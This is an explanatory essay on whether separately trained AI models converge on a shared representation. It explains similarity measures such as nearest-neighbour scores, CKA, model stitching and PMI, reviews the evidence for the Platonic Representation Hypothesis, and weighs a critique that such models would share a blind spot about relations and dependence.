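# Do AI models converge on a shared representation, and would they share its blind spots?

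## The argument and how two models' representations are compared

Representational convergence is the growing similarity in how separately trained AI models represent their inputs. These models are neural networks, which process a word, a sentence or a photograph through a chain of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list at any point in the chain is the network's representation of the input at that point. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared representations across many models and often found similarities that nobody designed, sometimes between models trained on quite different data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this happens because models' representations approach one shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable.

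There is a hopeful way to take this. The LessWrong essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* spells out the reasoning: if all sufficiently capable models arrive at the same representation, an AI's inner categories need not be foreign to ours, and understanding a model becomes a matter of reading a map that people already share. A less cheerful critique starts from the same finding. Whatever a shared map leaves out, everyone who relies on it will miss. The critique has a particular omission in mind, and in full it runs like this:

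1. AI models trained independently converge on a shared representation of the world.
2. That representation encodes separability, the assumption that things, people included, have their own states and natures apart from their relations to others.
3. In important cases separability is false.
4. Systems that share the representation, or that engineers build on top of it, acquire the assumption.
5. So AI systems have a blind spot in common, a class of facts about relation and dependence that all of them regularly miss, and they cannot reveal it to one another.

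Steps 1 and 4 are empirical. Researchers can measure whether models become more alike, and they can train one model on another's output and see what carries over. Step 3 is philosophical, and no measurement of an AI model bears on it. Step 2 needs both kinds of work. Someone first has to say what it would mean for a pattern of numbers to contain an assumption about how things exist, and only then can researchers test for one. Step 5 is the conclusion, but it can also be tested, because it implies that different models will go wrong on the same cases more often than expected by chance.

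The steps are less tightly connected than their numbering implies. Researchers have tested step 1 by looking for partial similarity between models. Two models can be similar in many ways but differ in the part that carries the assumption, in which case the conclusion fails even though something close to step 1 holds. The conclusion could also hold if step 1 is false. If most systems descend from a few ancestors or learn from the same text, they could all have the assumption even if independent models don't tend to converge.

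Nobody appears to have published the five steps as one argument. Vanessa Andreotti, who leads the Meta-Relationality and AI project at the University of Victoria with Rene Suša, comes closest to steps 2 to 4. In *105*, the 105th in a series of annotated chatbot conversations, Andreotti (2026) writes that most commercial systems carry "the ontology of modernity by default". Ontology here means a set of assumptions about what exists and how things relate, and the first one Andreotti lists is the separation of objects and subjects. The project's first foundational paper, *Everything Is Nature* by Machado de Oliveira and Senge (2026), starts from the claim that AI systems are part of nature. Sia's *What AI Is Actually Made Of*, a popular essay that draws on the project, is closer to the wording of the critique. Sia describes separability as the assumption that the world consists of distinct,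 independent things, and writes that AI built on that assumption reflects it back into the world.

Neither Andreotti nor Sia appeals to convergence, but both believe that a chatbot moves away from the assumption once a user bases the conversation on a different view of reality. Sia attributes this to the training text, which includes contemplative and Indigenous writing. This would count against a strong reading of step 5, because a blind spot that a few well-chosen messages can remove is a weak one. But the evidence consists of conversations, some of them compressed and reconstructed for publication, and a chatbot that writes fluently about entanglement when invited to may only be matching the tone of the invitation. The transcripts can't distinguish this from a change in the underlying representation, so evidence about representations has to come from inside the network.

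### Representations, embeddings and kernels

A representation written as a list of numbers is an embedding. It places the input at a point in a space with one axis for each number. Two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper. A layer of a modern network has thousands of neurons, so it gives a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but we can still measure distances and angles in it the usual way. Huh and colleagues formally define a representation as a function $f$ that assigns such a list to every input in some domain.

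Within one model, two inputs have similar representations when their lists of numbers, drawn as arrows from the origin, point in similar directions. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model in which the arrow for "dog" is close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

The raw numbers in two models' representations can't be compared directly. Suppose a researcher looks up "dog" in two networks and finds that the first number is 0.31 in one list and −1.7 in the other. The researcher can't conclude anything from this, because training starts from random numbers, and which neuron ends up with which role is an accident of that start. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, produces a network that behaves identically but has its lists in a different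 order. Rotating the whole cloud of points also leaves the network's behavior unchanged if the reverse rotation is built into the grid of weights by which the next layer multiplies its input. The two lists may also differ in length.

What does survive a rotation is the relation of the points to one another. Take a toy network with two neurons where "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0.98, 0.17). Turn the space by a quarter and "dog" becomes (0, 1) while "cat" becomes (−0.17, 0.98). No number has stayed in its place, yet the angle between the two arrows is the same ten degrees as before. So researchers compare angles and distances, and leave the coordinates alone. They collect them in a table called the kernel, which has a row and a column for every input and in each cell the inner product of two embeddings:

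$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

To get an inner product, multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results. For arrows of length one it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so that 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For dog and cat it is 0.98 before the quarter turn and 0.98 after. The general proof takes one line. If $R$ is a rotation, then $R^\top R$ is the identity, and

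$$\langle R f(x_i), R f(x_j) \rangle = f(x_i)^\top R^\top R f(x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle.$$

Stretching, however, can change the kernel. If one network's space is a copy of the other's with a few axes stretched to ten times their length, the angles change and so does the table. This matters because matches that allow stretching are also common. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites as separate evidence the finding that simple linear maps, which can stretch as well as rotate, can closely align the embedding spaces of different modalities.

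A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, video or sound. Kernels make it possible to compare models across modalities, even though a vision model cannot take in a sentence and a plain language model cannot take in a photograph. The comparison requires a set of matched pairs, and Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia images with their captions. They ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and built a table from each model's representations. Row 17 of the first table shows how similar the vision model's representation of image 17 is to its representation of every other image, and row 17 of the second does the same for the captions. The two tables have the same shape, so they can be compared directly. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described the procedure to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

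### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

There are many ways to compare two tables. Huh and colleagues rely mainly on the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which uses only a small part of each. For every input $i$, list its $k$ closest neighbours in model A and its $k$ closest in model B, and take the share of names that appear on both lists. The score is the average of that share over all $n$ inputs:

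$$m = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_A(i) \cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $S_A(i)$ is the set of neighbours in model A, and the bars count the members that the two sets have in common.

Five household items are enough to work it by hand. Let each model have two neurons and let every arrow have length one, so that a single angle fixes each embedding and the nearest neighbour is the item at the smallest angular distance. With $k = 2$:

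| Item | Angle in A | Angle in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Share in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0° | 100° | cat, bicycle | cat, cup | 1/2 |
| cat | 10° | 115° | dog, bicycle | dog, cup | 1/2 |
| bicycle | 30° | 180° | cat, dog | spoon, cup | 0 |
| spoon | 70° | 162° | cup, bicycle | cup, bicycle | 1 |
| cup | 80° | 150° | spoon, bicycle | spoon, bicycle | 1 |

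As expected, the raw angles in the two models are unrelated. Both models place the dog beside the cat and the cup beside the spoon. They differ on the bicycle, which is on the animals' side in A and the tableware's side in B, perhaps because A groups things that move and B groups things from a shop. The shares add up to 3, and dividing by the five items gives a score of 0.6.

That sounds like decent agreement. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) quotes Maria Brbić, whose laboratory at the Swiss university re-examined the evidence for convergence, on the doubt that kept coming back to the team: "what did the similarity scores actually mean?" To answer that, one needs to know what two unrelated models would score. Pick any item. Model A has $k$ neighbours for it, out of $n - 1$ candidates. If model B has no relation to A, its $k$ neighbours are in effect a random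 draw from the same candidates, so each of A's neighbours has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of turning up on B's list as well. On average, then, $k \times k/(n-1)$ names match. Dividing by $k$ turns this into a share:

$$\mathbb{E}[m] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove the same formula for independent representations with no tied distances. For the household items it gives 2/4, or 0.5. The score of 0.6 is therefore barely above chance, and five items were far too few for a useful comparison.

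To compare images with captions, Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$, so chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%. Their highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, about sixteen times chance. Even at that score, on average fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model are among the ten nearest to its caption in the language model. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference that still needs explaining.

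The 1% baseline is also slightly too low. Nobody knows in advance which layers of a vision model and a language model should match, so Huh and colleagues scored the pairs of layers and kept the maximum. With 12 layers in one model and 24 in the other, there are 288 pairs, and the highest of 288 scores will exceed a typical one even if all of them are due to chance. Other choices matter at least as much. A caption is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own list of numbers, and researchers have to reduce these to a single list. Averaging over the tokens gave the published trend, but using only the last token gave no strong signal of alignment. The result may also depend on the inputs. Christopher Wolfram, who studies language models at the University of Chicago, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that a test on one dataset leaves open what would happen on "some weirder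 dataset".

### Centered kernel alignment, and local against global likeness

The mutual nearest-neighbour score throws away most of the table. With 1,024 inputs there are more than half a million pairs, and the score depends only on which names make each input's top ten. It does not even register their order within the ten. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, goes to the other extreme and uses every cell:

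$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}}, \qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Trace}(\bar{K}\bar{L})$$

$K$ and $L$ are the two models' kernels, and the bar means that each table has been centred by subtraction so that every row and column averages zero. After centring, each cell shows roughly how much more or less alike two inputs are than one would expect from the rest of their row and column. The trace multiplies the two centred tables cell by cell and adds up the results. (HSIC is short for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a general measure of statistical dependence.) The sum is large when the pairs of inputs that are unusually alike in one model are also unusually alike in the other, and likewise for pairs that are unusually unlike. The denominator rescales the result so that it runs from 0 to 1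 and does not change if all of one model's numbers are multiplied by ten. CKA is similar to a correlation coefficient, but it compares two whole tables.

For the household items, CKA is about 0.45, which should again be compared with the chance level rather than with zero. Randomly shuffling the item names in one model removes any real correspondence, yet CKA still averages about 0.26 over all shuffles, partly because it sums products in which chance matches never fully cancel. Gröger and colleagues show that this chance level rises with the number of neurons per layer relative to the number of inputs, so two wide networks can have a high CKA even when they are unrelated. The chance level of the neighbour score depends only on $k$ and $n$, which the researcher chooses. This is a good practical reason to use the neighbour score when the models differ in size.

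The two measures also capture different kinds of similarity. If someone cut a map of Europe into countries and rearranged them, pasting Portugal beside Poland, every town except a few on the borders would keep its neighbours. The original and rearranged maps would agree locally, so their nearest-neighbour score would be high, but they would disagree globally, so CKA would drop. If someone instead kept the countries in place and scrambled the towns within each one, long distances would be nearly right and CKA would stay high, but the nearest-neighbour score would drop because the towns would have different neighbours.

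Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality, so they switched to a local measure. They argue that CKA is stricter than the question requires, since it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how unlike an orange and Bill Gates are. To check how the two measures are related, they built a hybrid that computes CKA but counts a pair of inputs only when, in both models, the second is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the first. With $k$ at its maximum, the hybrid is ordinary CKA. As they lowered $k$, the tendency of better language models to match vision models became clearer.

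Huh and colleagues chose their measure after another had shown little, which is a fair reason for concern, but they reported both. Across the 78 vision models in their study, most of the measures they tried ranked pairs of models in much the same way. The choice of measure mattered more when comparing vision models with language models. The 2024 result is about neighbourhoods, which limits its support for the five-step argument. Separability is supposed to be an assumption about things in general, and two models can agree on what lies near "dog" while arranging everything else differently.

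### Model stitching

Researchers have another method that bypasses similarity tables. In model stitching they cut two trained networks in the middle and join the first half of one to the second half of the other. Since the coordinates do not match at the cut, they insert a connecting layer $h$ between the halves. It is usually an affine map, $h(v) = Av + b$, which can rotate, stretch and shift the space but cannot bend it. The new network is

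$$F = g_{\text{late}} \circ h \circ f_{\text{early}}$$

where the input passes first through the early layers of $f$, then through $h$, then through the late layers of $g$. The researchers train $h$ on some task, leave both halves as they are, and see how well the hybrid performs. If it does nearly as well as the originals, the late layers of $g$ can use what the early layers of $f$ produce, after no more than a change of coordinates.

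Huh and colleagues trace the method to Lenc and Vedaldi, who in 2015 joined a network trained to classify objects to one trained to classify scenes. The combined network still worked, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2022 Merullo and colleagues extended the method across modalities by feeding a vision model's output into a language model through a single linear layer. The combined model could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

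Stitching and CKA can disagree about the same two networks. Stretching a representation changes its kernel, but an affine connecting layer can undo the stretch, so a pair may stitch well and still score poorly on CKA. Stitching has the advantage of testing whether one network can use the other's representation. If the hybrid network performs the task well, the match is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the measure. But the result holds only for that task, and it is weaker evidence of similarity when the connecting layer is more powerful. A deep enough $h$ could learn the whole task by itself and would then "match" any two networks, as long as the early half had not destroyed the information the task needs.

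Researchers can also stitch networks together without training a connecting layer. They pick a set of anchor inputs and describe every other input by its similarity to each anchor. These descriptions no longer depend on either network's own coordinates, so the second half of a network trained on them can also take them from a different network's first half. Moschella and colleagues used this method in 2022 to join text models across languages. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes more recent work in materials science, on seven models that predict the forces between atoms. The researchers used certain arrangements of atoms as anchors, mapped all seven models into one space and found that they organise chemical information in very similar ways. They could also stitch together parts of the models' internal representations.

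### Likeness of structure and likeness of content

All of these methods compare structure, which leaves open whether two networks with the same structure also represent the same things. The philosophical literature on convergence emphasizes this question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a match between two systems' relations cannot explain why an internal state represents one content and not another, or how a system tells a correct representation from an error or a mere correlation. Huh and colleagues could reply that their claim is more modest. They use "a representation of reality" to mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, and a statistical model of that sort consists mostly of structure.

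*Reality and Practice* accepts the observations of convergence and the use of kernels, but objects to the Platonic language around them. It reads the mathematics as entirely relational, because an embedding matters only through its similarity to other embeddings. This fits oddly with step 2, because a critic who says that the shared representation treats the world as made of self-standing things is describing a representation that researchers identify only by the relations among its points.

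The oddity does not refute step 2, because a kernel records how similar two representations are, not whether the things they represent depend on each other. Suppose that the embeddings of "nurse" and "patient" lie close together in two models, and that every score described above is as high as it can be. Both models may represent the nurse and the patient as two people who happen to appear in the same sentences, or both may represent the fact that nobody is a nurse except in relation to patients. A similarity of 0.9 between the two words is compatible with either, so testing step 2 requires something other than a better similarity score.

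## The case that models converge on a shared representation

In 2024, Huh and colleagues at MIT drew on scattered findings of similarity between networks to propose that networks are converging on a shared representation. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In their account, training data are the shadows, and networks gradually recover the reality that casts them. Bansal and colleagues had described a weaker possibility in 2021, in which all well-performing networks represent the world alike, and called it the "Anna Karenina scenario" after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Huh and colleagues go further by also specifying what the networks would agree on. Most later work on step 1 of the critique starts from their paper.

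### The two comparisons

For the first comparison, Huh and colleagues measured the competence of 78 vision models and the similarity of their representations. They measured competence by how many of 19 image-classification tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark each model solved. A task counted as solved if a simple classifier, working from the model's representations, reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They measured similarity with the mutual nearest-neighbour score, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs of places. They then grouped the models by competence and averaged the similarity score within each group. Models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from one another.

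The mix of models limits what this trend can prove. Forty-nine of the 78 models are the same small network, ResNet-18, trained by one method on 49 different image collections, some of them synthetic. Another eleven are ResNet-50s, nine of them trained on synthetic images, and one more is an untrained ResNet-50. Only 17 are vision transformers, which share their basic design with today's language models. A network trained only on artificial patterns will probably do badly on photographs and also group them strangely, so part of the trend may come from the training data. Huh and colleagues could accept this, since they think better data also drives convergence, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competence.

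The second comparison used the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions described earlier. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) in several sizes, and Huh and colleagues rated each by how well it predicted four million tokens of web text. The vision models were transformers trained in different ways. Some had learned to classify photographs, some to fill in hidden patches, and some, such as DINOv2, to find regularities in unlabelled images. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its caption neighbourhoods matched the vision models' image neighbourhoods, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was the 0.16 mentioned earlier, well above chance but far from a perfect match.

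CLIP models matched language models more closely than other vision models did, and the match weakened when engineers trained the CLIP models further on image classification. CLIP learns from images paired with captions, so a closer match is expected. This result is a sensible check on the measure, but not evidence that *independent* models converge.

Huh and colleagues also found that language models with representations closer to DINOv2's did better on a test of common sense and on school mathematics. Common-sense scores again rose in a straight line with similarity to DINOv2, while mathematics scores stayed low and then climbed steeply. Huh and colleagues take this as support for the idea that models represent reality more accurately as they converge. The support is fairly weak, because larger models tend to do better on everything, and a correlation across models of different sizes can't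 show whether representing captions more as a vision model represents images helps with arithmetic.

### Three proposed causes

Training searches the functions a network can compute for one that makes few errors on the data. Huh and colleagues argue that three parts of this process push models towards convergence: the tasks, the range of functions, and the bias towards some functions over others.

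According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, fewer representations will work for models trained on more data and more tasks, because each new task rules some out. Many representations are good enough to tell cats from dogs, but fewer are good enough to also judge distances and read street signs. The argument assumes that different models face overlapping demands, and that the remaining representations are similar to one another. The second assumption doesn't follow from the first, because the few representations that meet the same demands can still be very different. For example, a number whose square is 4 can be 2 or −2, and requiring it to be whole and even as well doesn't bring the candidates any closer together.

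The capacity hypothesis is that larger models are more likely to find the best representation. Two small networks may each get as close to it as their size allows and still learn different representations, while two large ones can both reach it. This assumes that a single best representation exists, that it is at least approximately the same for different training objectives, and that there is enough data and good enough optimisation to find it.

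Even then, two networks could compute the same answers in different ways, and a network with billions of parameters has room for very convoluted ones. Under the simplicity bias hypothesis, networks tend towards the simpler ones. Engineers often encourage this by penalising large weights or switching off random neurons during training, but deep networks seem to prefer simple solutions even without such help. Huh and colleagues assume that the bias gets stronger with size. Their argument also requires "simple" to mean roughly the same thing for different architectures, but what is simple for one may be awkward for another.

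*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, by Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp, makes the good objection that all three explain why shared structure might increase, but not why there is any to begin with.

If scale and varied training push models towards a representation of the real world, and brains represent that world too, the same factors should make models more brain-like. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 brain-imaging studies. In 22 of them, researchers fitted a linear map from a model's activations to the brain's responses and checked how well it predicted new responses. Several found better predictions from larger models. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed, which suggests that part of it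 came from larger models giving the map more activations to fit. The results on task variety are also mixed. One team found that training on many kinds of instructions improved the match by 6% on average, and another found no significant benefit after controlling for size. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies support the hypothesis. I'd call them weak evidence for the proposed causes, because the best-controlled comparison of size went against it.

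### Pointwise mutual information and the ideal learner

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical candidate for the representation that models approach. It rests on pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose the world is a stream of events, each involving one of four items. An observer repeatedly picks an event and a second event close to it in time, and after 64 such pairs has these counts:

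| | dog | cat | spoon | cup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| spoon | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| cup | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Every row adds up to 16, so each item has a probability of 1/4. If nearby events were independent, every cell would contain 64 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 4. Dog and cat occur together 6 times, which is 1.5 times the chance level, so their PMI is 0.58 (using base-2 logarithms). Dog and spoon occur together once, which is a quarter of the chance level, so their PMI is −2. Each item has a PMI of 1 with itself.

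Now take a contrastive learner, a network that trains by telling genuine pairs from false ones. In the simplest version, it receives two observations and has to judge whether they came from nearby events or from independent draws. It gives its answer as the inner product of the two embeddings. If a share $p$ of the training pairs are genuine, the best possible answer is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine:

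$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)\,P(b)} = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The last term is the same for every pair, so the ideal learner's kernel is the PMI table plus a constant. More commonly, the network is trained to pick an item's true partner from a set of candidates, and van den Oord and colleagues showed in 2018 that this also leads to PMI. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) uses that result, with an offset that may depend on the first item of the pair. When both items go through the same network, the offset must be a constant, because neither the inner product nor PMI changes when the two items are swapped.

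In the example, three numbers per item are enough. Dog can be (1.18, 0.46, 0), cat (1.18, −0.46, 0), spoon (−1.18, 0, 0.46) and cup (−1.18, 0, −0.46). The inner product of dog and cat is 1.39 − 0.21 = 1.18, which is their PMI of 0.58 plus 0.60. The inner product of dog and spoon is −1.39, which is their PMI of −2 plus 0.60, apart from rounding. A learner would end up with this constant of 0.60 if about 60% of its training pairs were genuine.

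So far there is only one modality. To bring in a second, Huh and colleagues assume that each event produces exactly one observation in each modality, and that no two events produce the same one. Then the table for photographs is the table for events with different labels, and so is the table for words. With $x$ for photographs, $y$ for words and $z$ for the events behind both,

$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b) \rangle - c_X = \mathrm{PMI}(z_a, z_b) = \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b) \rangle - c_Y.$$

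A vision model and a language model that never met would have the same kernel, up to a constant.

The argument depends mostly on the one-to-one condition, which is easy to break. Suppose the writers in our small world say "pet" for both dogs and cats. The first two rows and columns of the word table merge, "pet" occurs next to "pet" 28 times where chance would give 16, and its PMI with itself is 0.81. The text no longer distinguishes dogs from cats, although the photographs still do. Real sentences leave out most of what a camera records, and many different photographs can show the same event.

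The derivation also requires the world to consist of discrete events. The learner needs enough data to recover the true frequencies, and its training has to reach the optimum. Text and images have to sample events at the same rates, which they surely don't, since people photograph weddings far more often than tax returns. Finally, there must be a set of arrows whose inner products reproduce the table. Huh and colleagues prove that there is one when the world is smooth enough, under a condition they call "somewhat strict".

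Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that PMI explains the convergence of real models. Embeddings typically have at most about 4,000 numbers, while the PMI table for a real training set covers billions of items. Embeddings this short could reproduce the table only if it had a very simple structure, and the three researchers know of no evidence that it does. Popular contrastive models also learn a scaling factor during training, so their optimum no longer matches PMI. Large language models are not contrastive learners, so it is unclear how the result applies to them. Even when two contrastive models have equal kernels, *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) needs further assumptions to show that a linear map relates them, and still more to show that the map is a rotation.

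As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues counted which pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, computed PMI from 300,000 such pairs, and used the result to map colours in three dimensions. They made similar maps from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. After rotation and scaling, all the maps looked roughly like a standard chart of how people perceive colour. Colour is a favourable case, though, because it has few dimensions and both images and text reflect its structure. For broader vocabulary, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that co-occurrence shapes representations. Words on related topics clustered robustly in three of four language models, while disguised synonyms did so in only one.

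If models do converge on PMI, their shared kernel also cannot represent one-sided relations. PMI is the same in both directions, so it cannot record that an infant depends on its mother in a way that she does not depend on the infant. A system with only a table of PMI values would miss many facts about dependence. Real networks compute much more than a table of similarities, so they would not necessarily have this blind spot.

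### What Huh and colleagues concede

Huh and colleagues list several limitations of their hypothesis. The most basic is that different modalities carry different information. Words can't fully describe a total solar eclipse, for example, and it's hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in an image. For such cases, they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models become alike only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity.

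They ran a preliminary test of this by having a language model shorten very detailed descriptions of photographs to various lengths, then comparing vision and language models as before. Longer captions gave higher scores. This fits the idea of a ceiling, so part of the gap between 0.16 and 1 may be due to terse Wikipedia captions.

Huh and colleagues also concede that robotics had not shown the same convergence as vision and language, which they attribute partly to slow, expensive hardware and a lack of varied data. Nor do they expect convergence in systems with one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structure, since a shortcut may serve such a system better than a general representation. A blind spot that depends on convergence would therefore not extend to all AI systems.

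They also accept that some of the convergence may come from the people who build the models. Developers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they choose designs that run well on the available chips. This explanation competes with the hypothesis, but it makes less difference to the critique, because models made alike by their builders' habits could still all miss the same things.

### Translation between unpaired embedding spaces

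Two unlabeled star charts drawn at different angles can be matched by turning one until it fits over the other, because constellations are irregular. Similarly, if two models arrange texts in the same irregular shape, it should be possible to match them by shape alone, without knowing in advance which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers for tasks such as search.

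Their system, vec2vec, is a network that translates embeddings from model A into a shared space and from there into the space of model B. For each pair of models, they trained it on a million passages embedded by A and a million *different* passages embedded by B. No passage was embedded by both models, so the network had to learn from three indirect requirements. A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, should be unable to do so. An embedding translated to B and back should return to where it started. Translation should preserve the similarities between embeddings. When Jha and colleagues dropped any one of these requirements for a test pair of models, the share of exact matches fell from 91% to zero.

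To test a translator, they took a new passage, translated its embedding from model A, and ranked 8,192 genuine model B embeddings by how close they were to the result. Random ranking would place the right one at about 4,096 on average. For pairs of models built on different underlying networks, which are the informative cases, the right embedding came first between 82% and nearly 100% of the time, and its average rank was between 1 and 3. Without translation, it almost never came first.

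The more widely cited number, cosine similarity, is less impressive than it looks. Jha and colleagues report similarities of up to 0.92 between translated and true embeddings in their main results (the introduction gives 0.96). But the 0.92 is for two models built on the same underlying network, whose embeddings already matched perfectly before translation. A high cosine similarity is also weak evidence of a good translation in this setting. Between the models Granite and GTE, vec2vec had a cosine similarity of 0.87 and found the right embedding 95% of the time, while an older matching method had 0.85 and essentially never found it. Embeddings in the target space are probably so close together that even a wrong one scores well, so I would rely on the ranks instead.

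The translators had trained on Wikipedia passages and real search questions, and they also worked on tweets, mostly with little loss. They did much worse on medical records, where the right embedding came first between 1% and 60% of the time for models with different underlying networks. In translation from CLIP to Granite, the right embedding came first in 72% of cases, but between CLIP and GTE it almost never did in either direction. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs, so a poor translator may mean that the shared structure is missing or just that training failed to find it.

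This near-perfect matching among thousands of candidates is the strongest single piece of evidence that shared structure exists, because neither chance overlap nor a loose similarity measure could produce it. Using only the translated embeddings, Jha and colleagues also recovered some information from as many as 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, for the best pairs of models. But the models all embed text and have similar training objectives, and Jha and colleagues restrict their "strong" version of the hypothesis to networks that share an objective and a modality. Their result is not evidence that a language model and a robot's vision system represent the world alike.

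### Objects and attributes

Bangachev and colleagues propose a different candidate for what models share. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which is older than the debate over convergence, a network represents an input roughly as a sum of directions, one for each attribute that the input has. The representation of a photo of a dog on a beach would be a dog direction plus a sand direction plus a sea direction, with some weight on each. They write this as

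$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X) \odot M(X)) + \eta.$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes the input has, and it is the same for every model. $M(X)$ contains the weight a particular model gives to each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists position by position. $A$ holds the model's direction for each attribute, and $\eta$ is noise. On this account, models share $Z$, but the other terms obscure it.

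If that is right, stripping away the rest should make models look more alike. Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from 24 models, using captioned photographs. These small networks rewrite each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, in this case between 32 and 128 out of 16,384. After the rewriting, models usually agreed more on an input's ten nearest neighbours, especially models of different modalities. The few exceptions were mostly between models of the same modality. Simply subtracting each model's average representation also raised agreement for every pair.

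They also found that models agree more on common words than on rare ones, and that the disagreement is roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency. The error of an average grows in the same way as the sample shrinks. This fits the view that much of the remaining difference between models is noise from limited data, which more training would reduce. However, the largest model in these experiments had four billion parameters, and the biggest current ones have more than a trillion.

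A list of objects, each with its own attributes, is much closer to what the critique calls separability than a PMI table is. I would not make too much of this yet, because an attribute can itself be relational, such as "on a lead" or "somebody's sister". A sparse autoencoder also returns a list of separate components whatever it is applied to, so getting one is no evidence about how the network divides up the world, but the match between lists from different models is.

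### World models

Photographs and captions are static. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how a scene will change after an action, which is closer to what a robot needs. They froze several existing vision models and trained a six-layer predictor on top of each, in five simulated tasks including navigating a maze, pushing a block and handling a rope. They then compared the predictors' internal representations with those of a reference predictor, chosen because it planned well.

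Predictors on top of SigLIP and MAE, two vision transformers trained quite differently, mostly became more like the reference over ten passes through the data. Li and colleagues found that in most cases the likeness to the reference dropped at the start of a predictor's training and then recovered, while the predictors did not in general become more like their own vision models. So at least some of the likeness came from learning to predict, rather than from the vision models. In longer runs, of up to about 50 passes, the likeness to the reference sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed flat.

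The predictor on top of a ResNet kept the lowest scores throughout, and poor task performance doesn't fully explain why. In the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the predictors on the three larger DINOv2 models, which were much closer to the reference. This is a problem for the capacity and multitask hypotheses in their simple form, since systems with different representations did about equally well on the same task. It suggests that architecture matters more than Huh and colleagues' account implies, although one small ResNet is weak evidence.

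Li and colleagues also stitched predictors together, taking the first three layers from one and the last three from another. The combined predictors succeeded 72% to 90% of the time in the maze and 0% to 64% of the time in a harder task with a wall. The two that failed took their first three layers from the MAE predictor. Small non-linear networks connected the two halves, so this is weaker evidence than stitching with a linear layer. The predictors also had the same design and learned from the same simulations, so only the vision models underneath were independent.

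### The wider evidence

Ramidi and Scharp review studies of text, images, sound, smell and brain activity, and the effects vary widely in size. At the strong end, Schnaus and colleagues matched images to words with no paired examples, using only the pattern of similarities within each. With ten categories, they got up to 100% right when they could try every possible matching. A more scalable version correctly classified 51% of the images in a standard test where guessing would give 10%. At the weak end, He and colleagues compared word embeddings with electrical brain responses and found average correlations of 0.06 and 0.09. The review counts both results as alignment, but they probably don't show the same thing.

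Ramidi and Scharp also distinguish five claims that people tend to conflate in this debate: that different representations have a common structure, that this structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures reality at its most fundamental level. They defend the first, grant that considerable evidence supports the second, take no position on the third and fourth, and reject the last. The critique depends on a version of the first claim but not on the shared structure being accurate, since step 3 implies that the structure is inaccurate in an important respect.

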